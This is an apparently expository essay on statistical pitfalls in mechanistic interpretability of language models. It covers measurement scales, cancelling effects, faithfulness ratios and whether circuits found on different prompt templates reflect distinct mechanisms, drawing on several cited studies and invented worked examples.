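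*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses logarithms throughout. Its models judge whether one sentence follows from another. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may describe a joint effort. Changing the verb phrase multiplies the odds of answering "doesn't follow" by some factor, and the total effect is the logarithm of that factor. For RoBERTa-large, the total effect averaged 0.779 over 164 pairs, which corresponds to a geometric mean factor of about 2.2.

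The standard deviation was 1.279 for RoBERTa-large and was larger than the mean in five of the six models. If RoBERTa-large's effects followed a bell curve, about 27% of the pairs would have an effect in the opposite direction. A t-test showed that the mean was well above zero, but it couldn't show that the model drew the distinction on most pairs.

Ban and colleagues also like log odds ratios because the direct and indirect effects then add up exactly to the total. They add up because the indirect effect is measured with the edit already in place, not because of the logarithm. In the Anna and Peter example, the NDE of −3.5 and the indirect effect measured that way, −2.5, also add up to the total of −6.0 on the plain scale.

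The scale can also affect whether components seem to work together. Vig and colleagues changed GPT-2 small's neurons one at a time, and the average effects summed to 4.0. Changing all the neurons at once gave an effect of 112.3, which they interpret as synergy. But if 100 neurons each raised a ratio by 4%, their separate effects would also sum to 4.0, while together they would multiply the ratio by 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50. On a log scale, the separate effects would add up to the joint effect. Some of the reported synergy could therefore come from using ratios.

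Vig and colleagues tested the robustness of their results by trying other measures on Winobias, a set of sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", in which they changed the pronoun. Larger models generally had larger effects on every measure, but the size of the increase varied widely between measures. From the distilled model to GPT-2 XL, the effect grew about ninefold when measured as a proportional change, 4.6-fold as a difference in normalised probabilities, and only 1.3-fold as total variation distance (half the summed absolute changes in the two probabilities).

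### Effects that cancel

If a head has an effect of +2 on one prompt and −2 on another, its average effect is zero and the average of the absolute values is 2. The plain average is the right one for predicting the net result of patching the head on both prompts, but a researcher using it to find heads that matter would miss this one.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a fast way to find influential components. It defines a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, so opposite effects cancel. Its gradient-based estimate instead takes the absolute value for each prompt pair before averaging, to reduce the chance of missing a component. For the head with effects of +2 and −2, the contribution is therefore 0 but the estimate is 2, even if the gradient estimate for each pair is exact.

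Noise also inflates the mean of absolute values. Suppose an edge has no effect on any prompt, but the gradient method's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean of the absolute estimates will be about 0.4 however many prompts are used. The absolute value of the mean will usually be about 0.04 with 100 prompts, and will keep shrinking with more. An edge with a steady, accurately measured effect of 0.3 would therefore rank below the edge with no effect by the mean of the absolute estimates, but well above it by the absolute value of the mean.

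With exact patching there is no such measurement noise, so the absolute values reflect real effects. Some of these may still have little to do with the task. For instance, a head might respond to the object in an IOI prompt and happen to slightly change the difference between the two names' logits. It helps to report both numbers, because the effects nearly all have the same sign if the absolute value of the mean is close to the mean of the absolute values, and largely cancel if it's much smaller.

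Effects can also cancel within a single prompt pair. Suppose a component raises the outcome by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.2. If a gradient method overestimates the size of the second effect by 4%, it estimates that effect as −4.992 and the net effect as only 0.008. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Some of the most serious misses they corrected this way had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their net effects.

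A researcher could also drop the prompts with the wrong sign, but this changes what the average measures. For most of their Winobias results, Vig and colleagues removed examples with a negative total effect, along with the lowest quarter of the positive ones. In the distilled model, this left 61 of 160 examples, so only about half had a positive effect before filtering. Filtering raised the average from 0.012 to 0.118. Vig and colleagues report total effects both with and without the filter. The filtered average describes how strongly the model responds when it responds in the expected direction, and it would usually be positive even if the effects were random.

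### Multiplying averages along a path

Researchers sometimes want the effect of a path with several steps, such as from the prompt to head A and on to the output. Let a be the amount by which the edit changes head A's output, and b the amount by which each unit of that change moves the logit difference. If the second step is linear, the effect along the path is ab on each prompt. It's tempting to average a and b separately and multiply the results, but

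E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

| | a and b on half the prompts | a and b on the other half | Product of averages | Average effect of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that go together | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unrelated constant steps | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps that avoid each other | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 |

The covariance is +1 in the top row, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the bottom row. In the bottom row, each step works on half the prompts, but the two never work on the same prompt, so the path has no effect on any of them. A diagram showing an average of 1 on each arrow would still suggest that the path works.

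The political scientist Adam Glynn warned about this mistake in 2012 for indirect effects in people, where it's hard to fix because nobody can observe both a and b for the same person. With a network, the researcher can multiply the two on each prompt before averaging, or patch the whole path directly, which also works when the steps aren't linear. The filter that researchers at Anthropic applied to a transcoder's connections also accounts for the covariance, because it counts the first feature's activation only where the second is active.

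### Faithfulness with a small denominator

Explaining one prompt at a time removes the average over prompts, but calculating faithfulness still involves dividing by the gap between the model's scores on the clean and counterfactual prompts. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1. For one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges. A hypothetical circuit that misses the model's score by 0.4 has an unfaithfulness of 0.8 if the gap is 0.5, and 80 if the gap is 0.005.

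The small denominator doesn't explain why a larger circuit should miss by more. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a poor circuit can match the model on one prompt by luck, so a better circuit may be closer to the model in general but further away on that prompt. They therefore suggest reporting, for each circuit size, the worst score among circuits of that size or larger. The resulting curve never gets worse as the circuit grows, but only because of how it is defined.

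Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts "largely benign" because extreme scores usually occur with small gaps and small absolute misses. This pattern held for most templates of three tasks in two models. The exception was the greater-than task, where the miss first rose with the gap and then fell, so Wu and colleagues left out the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of gaps.

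Their own analysis also suggests that the denominator is only part of the explanation. When they compared a prompt that has a small gap with one that has a large gap, the most important edges contributed much more on the second prompt, while the minor edges contributed only slightly more. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a smaller share of the total on prompts with small gaps, so it explains those prompts less completely, even though there is less to explain. That might be a problem for someone who wants to know why the model was nearly undecided on a particular prompt.

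Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, are more pessimistic about similar results. (This is not the Miller who wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.) They tested the IOI circuit by dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences before dividing, which gave 87%. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher figure. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues found this variation concerning because a circuit can match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others.

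An invented pair of prompts shows what each order of calculation hides.

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.95 |

The mean of the ratios is 2.95, which makes the circuit look very inaccurate because one denominator is small. The ratio of the means is exactly 1, which makes the circuit look perfect because the two misses cancel. Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of means because researchers usually find circuits by averaging edge scores, so the circuit should explain the summed behaviour, and because this ratio is less sensitive to prompts with small gaps. But it also hides misses that cancel. Dividing the average absolute miss by the model's average logit difference avoids both problems. Here that gives 0.4/2.05, or about 0.20.

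Scores in the tens of thousands of percent almost certainly come from tiny denominators. The wide spread in the middle half of the scores is harder to explain this way, because a few extreme values don't affect it and GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI is rarely near zero. On this evidence, Wu and colleagues are right about the extreme scores, but the circuit also fits many ordinary prompts only loosely, as Miller and colleagues argue.

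Scores for a whole dataset can also be misleading. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. As the researchers lowered the threshold for including components, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and unsteadily.

### Reporting the spread

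No single number can describe effects that vary between prompts. Three invented heads, each patched on 100 prompts, all have a mean effect of 1:

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | 1 on every prompt | 20 on 5 prompts, 0 on 95 | 3 on 60 prompts, −2 on 40 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
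| Share of negative effects | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The median isn't affected much by a few extreme values, which is useful for ratios, but it doesn't reflect head B's effects. Medians also can't be combined across templates the way means can. A histogram would distinguish all three heads. When there are too many heads to plot, a compact table can give each head's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and its shares of positive and negative effects. Head B's large effects could still fall just beyond the 95th percentile, so the smallest and largest effects are worth adding.

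Effects for each template show whether the spread follows the wording. The total variance splits into two parts:

Var(effect) = average variance within templates + variance of the template means.

The intraclass correlation is the variance between templates divided by the total variance. Using the raw variance of the template averages overestimates it when each template has few prompts. Suppose effects have a variance of 0.36 within each template, and a researcher runs three prompts per template. Chance adds 0.36/3 = 0.12 to the variance of the template averages. If their observed variance is 0.20, only about 0.08 reflects real differences between templates. The templates' share of the total variance is therefore about 18%, whereas using the uncorrected 0.20 would give 36%.

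A preregistered replication from 2026 shows how much each layer of summary can hide. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, Kadu and colleagues studied Name Mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and the earlier S-Inhibition heads, which steer Name Movers away from the repeated name. They asked whether a Name Mover's effect stays the same when an S-Inhibition head changes. For example, if replacing the Name Mover's output shifts the logit difference by 0.50 before the change and 0.51 after it, the discrepancy is 0.01.

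They used 24 new prompts, three from each of eight templates, and 12 pairs of heads. For each prompt and pair, they calculated the root mean square of the discrepancy (the square root of the average squared value) over 256 combinations of replacement outputs. They then took the median over the pairs of heads for each prompt, and the median of those values over each template's three prompts. They also expressed each discrepancy as a percentage of the Name Mover's "swing", the range of its effect over the outputs they tried.

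| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy in logits | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Percentage of swing | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

All eight templates had discrepancies below the limits that Kadu and colleagues had registered, 0.10 logits and 1% of the swing. Among individual runs, however, the 90th percentile was 1.85% and the maximum was 6.86%, so more than a tenth of the runs exceeded 1%. Dividing by the swing also changes how the templates rank, since Template 4 has the second-largest discrepancy in logits but the second-smallest as a percentage.

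Expressing the discrepancy as a percentage of the swing also makes it look small. In an earlier exploratory run, the swing was typically 6.5 times the Name Mover's average effect, so the median discrepancy was 0.43% of the swing but 2.6% of the typical effect. The largest discrepancy within a run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect. Kadu and colleagues report all of these figures and say that they chose the limits after seeing the exploratory results. They still class the finding as exploratory, partly because a planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

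In the exploratory run, the discrepancies on a log scale had a standard deviation of 0.438 between prompts and 0.682 within them. Roughly 29% of the variance was therefore between prompts, and the rest was between pairs of heads on the same prompt. For this measure, testing only one pair of heads would have missed more of the variation than testing only one prompt.

Other papers report the spread in very different ways:

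| Paper | Main summary | What it reports about variation |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Mean proportional effect | Separate means by type of profession |
| Ban and colleagues | Mean log odds ratio | Standard deviation |
| McGrath and colleagues | Mean effect | Plots of individual prompts |
| Miller and colleagues | Average faithfulness, calculated in two orders | Middle half of the scores, split by name order |
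| uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | Mean divergence | 99th percentile, maximum and worst prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | Unfaithfulness on each prompt | Plots against the size of the gap, and results by template |
| Kadu and colleagues | Median for each template | 90th percentile and maximum |

These differences make it hard to compare results across papers. Comparing one study's standard deviation with another's 99th percentile requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and the heads in the invented example show how wrong that assumption can be.

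Researchers can avoid much of this problem by publishing the unit-level effects. The indirect effects of every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts fit in a file of less than a megabyte. Kadu and colleagues released the data from each run, so readers can calculate a mean or a worst case instead of a median of medians.

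## Whether different effects on different prompts mean different mechanisms

Suppose a head has an NIE of −2.0 on every prompt from one template and 0 on every prompt from another. Supporters of grouping prompts would suspect that the network uses a different mechanism for each template. Supporters of a single average might reply that the network does much the same thing on both. Publishing every unit-level effect wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the numbers.

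An effect may differ between two prompt templates for three main reasons. The network may compute the answer differently on each template. It may have several redundant routes to the answer, with small details of the prompt affecting which one shows the largest effect. Or the difference may be estimation noise. Patching measures the effect on a given prompt exactly, but gradient scores are approximate, and the circuit a researcher finds also depends on which prompts they sampled.

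### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about a circuit found on one group of prompts and tested on another. Suppose a researcher finds circuits on two separate samples from template A and on one sample from template B, then tests an A circuit on new prompts from both templates. These invented figures show the typical pattern for each explanation:

| Explanation | Jaccard index, two A circuits | Jaccard index, A and B circuits | Faithfulness of an A circuit on A | Faithfulness of an A circuit on B |
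|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct computations | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Redundant routes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Estimation noise | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The researcher needs to measure both overlap and faithfulness on B, because overlap alone can't be used to tell distinct computations from redundant routes, and faithfulness on B alone can't be used to tell redundant routes from noise. The explanations can also combine. If a network has many redundant routes, noise may determine which of them ends up in the circuit.

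A circuit can also pass a transfer test when the network uses more than one mechanism. The circuit that researchers found on a mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts worked on both tasks because it contained parts of both mechanisms. A large circuit may transfer between templates for the same reason.

The components may also do something the model needs on every prompt. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B for the capitals of countries, with two options per question. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, and the effect was nearly as large on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model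 relies on, and there was no sign that they carry information about any particular capital. Patching with values from a counterfactual prompt avoids measuring the effect of removing such a signal, because it leaves a constant signal unchanged.

### Circuits that follow the template

Wu and colleagues have the most striking evidence that circuits depend on the template. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from many templates. They chose a circuit size at which unfaithfulness averaged less than 0.2, then calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

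The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. The same two groups appeared when Wu and colleagues compared the full ranking of edges on each prompt, so the result doesn't depend on the cutoff for including edges in a circuit. Noise probably doesn't explain the low overlap between groups, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group. The remaining explanations are distinct computations and redundant routes.

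The templates may explain the split. In 6 of the 15 sentence frames, the clean and counterfactual prompts differ in their last word, as in "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents", so the model can choose the verb from the word it has just read. In the other 9, the edited words come earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", so attention heads have to carry the grammatical number forward. If the two groups follow this division, they would be closer to two tasks than to two ways of doing one task, because the model has to do something different in each.

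The paper's only test of a circuit on another prompt used one prompt of each kind, and transfer worked in one direction but failed in the other. The two circuits overlapped little, but they shared 164 edges, compared with about 17 expected for random circuits of the same sizes.

Wu and colleagues report similar patterns for IOI and greater-than, and for all three tasks in Pythia-160M. The IOI result in GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because the circuits had about 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the network, and their unfaithfulness still averaged more than 0.2. In greater-than, every prompt uses the same sentence, and the "templates" appear to differ only in the tens digit of the start year. A model seems unlikely to need a different mechanism for the 1340s than for the 1330s, so at least some of these differences probably have another cause.

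Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse training would help, since a network with few connections might have to reuse one circuit for every template. Other researchers had trained small transformers on code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which produces smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues compared circuits across templates on two coding tasks: closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, and predicting what follows "else" or "elif".

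| Model | Nonzero weights | Jaccard index across templates, quotation marks | Jaccard index across templates, else and elif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | all | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse | 14.8 million | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse | 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse | 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights, the closest match to the dense model in overall performance, had no more overlap than the dense model. Among the sparse models, overlap between the quotation-mark templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but overlap between the two tasks rose by about as much. The sparsest models may simply have had fewer components available, so they reused the same ones across templates and tasks.

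Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because people can phrase a task in more ways than anyone can test. They add that researchers who change a model's behaviour through a circuit can't predict what will happen on a template they haven't seen. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, though they admit there's no principled way yet to tell which templates those are.

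Low overlap between the templates' circuits isn't enough to support this conclusion. If the circuits are interchangeable, any one of them works for every template, and the number of possible templates doesn't matter.

### Different circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests interchangeability directly. Each prompt lists five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, and then repeats the first five. The model should answer with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, so some prompts use only common words and others only rare ones. A fifth condition, the control, samples words in proportion to their frequency. Three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models give 75 circuits.

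The researchers found the circuits with ACDC, which goes through the edges and removes each one that barely affects the output when patched. They then took the edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one condition. If those extra edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly on their own band.

| Model | Jaccard index, two samples from one band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy gained on the edges' own band | Accuracy gained on other bands |
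|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from two samples of one band, so most of the difference between circuits came from repeating the search on another sample. The gap was still statistically clear in every model. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet the circuits' accuracy on test prompts from another sample was 99% to 102% of their accuracy on test prompts from their own.

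However, the extra edges did raise accuracy, and by nearly as much on other bands as on their own, while the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.01 to 0.03. But about nine in ten of the extra edges appeared in just one of the three samples. This looks like a combination of redundancy and noise, where a circuit needs some additional edges, many different ones would work, and ACDC keeps particular ones largely by chance.

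The same pattern explains why edges present in all five conditions kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges present in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. So the useful core is the set of edges that most conditions share, because requiring an edge to appear in all five excludes too many.

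The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands got only 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute the gap to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the other circuits' edges. That's plausible, but the 20-point gap is still a substantial failure of the common-word circuits to transfer to rare words.

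The extra edges also had a small advantage on their own band, of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. The researchers regard this as a side effect of patching with counterfactual values, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, the extra edges added at most 0.004 to accuracy on any band in the three largest models, so there was almost no effect to compare between bands. When the researchers used mean values, the advantage in those models was about 0.05 to 0.07, larger than the original but not statistically significant. The evidence shows that any specialisation is small, but doesn't rule it out.

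They also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into a run on another, then checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. At the best layer, models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time. The rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands.

This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems. The best layer was late in the network (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example), where the residual stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms would pass the test if they both wrote the answer to the residual stream in the same form.

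The main results also held for subject-verb agreement, in prompts where the subject and a noun closer to the verb differ in number. The extra edges helped other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own. Only Pythia-410M had a statistically clear advantage on the band a circuit came from, of 1.9 percentage points. The 20-point asymmetry didn't carry over, and in four of the five models the asymmetry went the other way.

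### A test with two known rules

A method that never detects different mechanisms would also have produced these results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. The model had to either find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

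Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, and disabling the MLPs there damaged only the memorised answers. So the researchers knew before looking for any circuits that these six models used different components for the two rules.

| | Same rule, different samples | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 |
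| Accuracy when tested on the other's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

Circuits of those sizes would have a Jaccard index of 0.14 by chance. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when one depends on attention and the other on MLPs. The researchers acknowledge that this result doesn't show the method would find competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model, where they may be less clearly separated.

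The way researchers score a circuit can also hide the differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, rather than only the edges that the search selected. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions scored 0.85 higher in accuracy with this looser method than with the stricter one. A researcher using the looser method could conclude that almost any circuit transfers, because the method restores many of the missing connections.

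Even the stricter test can miss small own-band advantages. An advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test also treats an edge as the same regardless of where in the prompt the network uses it or what information the edge carries.

That last limit matters for IOI, where Franco and colleagues found that prompts with different name orders formed separate clusters in GPT-2 small. In typical circuits for the two orders, head (5,9) received nearly identical signals. Elsewhere in the circuits, two different heads, (3,2) and (4,7), carried similar signals. In Gemma-2-2B, some heads appeared in the circuits for two similar templates but responded to quite different signals. A transfer test can reveal when different components do the same work, but it may miss a head whose role changes between prompts.

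### How different two circuits for one task can be

The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* overlapped a good deal, with an average Jaccard index of at least 0.37 between bands. Its results therefore don't show that circuits with almost no overlap can be interchangeable, which is the case that matters for the two groups of agreement templates.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such circuits. After finding one circuit for IOI in GPT-2, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.04. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, even with all other edges set to zero. Both circuits were for the same task, so finding two circuits that barely overlap doesn't prove that they serve different tasks or different kinds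 of prompt.

It's less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits as separate routes. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to guessing between two names. But removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, so the model should still have done well if the second were a complete spare route. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or other edges interfere. A search through thousands of edges might also assemble a subnetwork that can do the task but plays little part in how the network normally works.

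Yavuz found separate sets of neurons that could each change a model's answer on the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain why there was more than one set. One question required a model to go from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Patching in the values that 12 neurons had on a question about the main character made the model answer "Simba". With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. Across similar questions in three models, patching the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

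These subsets don't have to be separate routes, though. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.5 logits and intervening on any one of six neurons reduces the lead by 1. Any three of them together will change the answer, so there are many pairs of disjoint subsets, but all six neurons may belong to one mechanism. The neurons' effects did roughly add up. Additivity would also explain why disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident, since fewer neurons are needed to overturn a smaller lead.

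The 12 neurons usually worked on rephrasings of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions, as one would expect if some of them carry information about the particular film or place. An effect can therefore fail to transfer because the content changed, even if the network follows the same steps.

### Whether the template and frequency studies conflict

The conclusions of Wu and colleagues and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* sound incompatible, but their experiments hardly overlap.

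| | Wu and colleagues | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Sentence frame | How common the words are |
| Circuits | One per prompt | One per sample of prompts |
| Main comparison | Shared edges | Performance on other groups |
| Jaccard index between groups | Almost 0 in the clearest case | 0.37 to 0.76 |

Both studies could be right. A model probably copies rare and common words in the same way, but a new sentence frame can change where the relevant word is and how far the information must travel. On subject-verb agreement, which both studies include, changing the words left most of the circuits' performance intact, while changing the frame produced the two groups.

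The missing experiment would test whether circuits found on one template work on others. A researcher could find an average circuit for each template on two separate samples, keep the circuits the same size, and test every circuit on new prompts from every template. If circuits from the two agreement groups failed on each other's prompts but worked on the second sample from their own template, that would be good evidence of distinct computations. If they worked on each other's prompts, the pessimism about task circuits would lose most of its support. If only one group's circuits worked on the other's prompts, the result would be harder to interpret, because those circuits might contain the other group's mechanism or might just be better circuits.

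*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* provides the closest existing evidence, which suggests the result would be mixed. Most of its pairs of task variants, some of which differed in syntax, transferred in only one direction. Overlap predicted the outcome poorly, with a median Jaccard index of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

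Overlap between circuits was more informative for a set of prompts about boxes in a list. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The Jaccard index between circuits also fell as the boxes got further apart, from 0.60 or more for neighbouring boxes to 0.41 for the first and eighth. This looks like a gradual change in how the model finds the answer, which would be hard to describe as either one mechanism or two.

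In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, circuits were more stable when the researchers paraphrased prompts than when they made bootstrap samples. This seems to be evidence against each wording having its own circuit, since paraphrasing should then have changed the circuits more. But the bootstrap circuits were unusually unstable, and the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, where the two groups of templates appeared. An average over many wordings can also stay stable even if each wording has its own circuit, provided the mix of wordings stays similar.

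On the IOI and greater-than tasks, rewording the prompts changed the average circuits no more than drawing new prompts did. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much the same in larger models that rate text. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions had a Jaccard index of 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for circuits from two halves of the same data. Renaming the labels that mark the parts of the prompt lowered the overlap by a further 0.10 to 0.25, in one case to about the overlap between circuits for two different tasks.

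Changing a prompt's structure can therefore alter the circuit a lot, though light rewording seems to have little effect. This fits the template and frequency studies reasonably well. But the paraphrase figures mostly measure edge overlap between circuits, so they can't show whether a structural change makes the model use a new mechanism or the same mechanism through different edges.

### Networks with known mechanisms

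A network with a known mechanism should be a better test. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten small networks built around a known computation, along with published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models. They ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times on each task, with 100 prompts per run, and made every circuit they found the same size as the known or published one.

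EAP-IG produced 30 different circuits in 30 runs on one of the networks with a known mechanism. On average, those circuits matched the full network's answers 100% of the time. A network with one known mechanism can therefore yield different circuits, although Geng and colleagues count two circuits as different even if only one edge differs.

Their main finding is that the worse of two circuits can get the better faithfulness score. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and counted a circuit as better if it gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts. They then checked which circuit's output probabilities were closer to the full model's, a common measure of faithfulness. In the pretrained models, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits.

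In these mistakes, the worse circuit typically matched the model's answers only 1 or 2 percentage points less often than the better one. But when zeros replaced the counterfactual values, the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose to between 38% and 44%, and for one method the average loss was about 12 points.

Geng and colleagues suspected that patches outside a circuit also disrupt the components inside it by giving them unfamiliar inputs. They took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored the original values of some connections outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the corrections held on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring the inputs to about 5% of the eligible components was enough. The search had many chances to succeed because it tried up to 50 restorations per pair, but the results still suggest that a few signals from outside the circuits can determine which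 circuit looks better.

The same problem could affect a transfer test. If a circuit found on template A fails on template B, it may lack part of B's mechanism, or it may contain the whole mechanism but depend on an outside signal that the patch removed. Geng and colleagues didn't compare groups of prompts, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

Their own standard for a better circuit isn't perfect either, because it also relies on patched runs. In the docstring task, the published circuit gave the full model's answer only 34% of the time. Several automatically discovered circuits did slightly better, but that doesn't make them better descriptions of the mechanism.

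A researcher who tests circuits across templates can at least check whether the result depends on the score. They can measure both faithfulness and how often each circuit gives the full model's answer, and repeat the test with different replacement values. If a circuit fails only when the replacement values are zeros, the failure is weak evidence about whether the two templates use different mechanisms.
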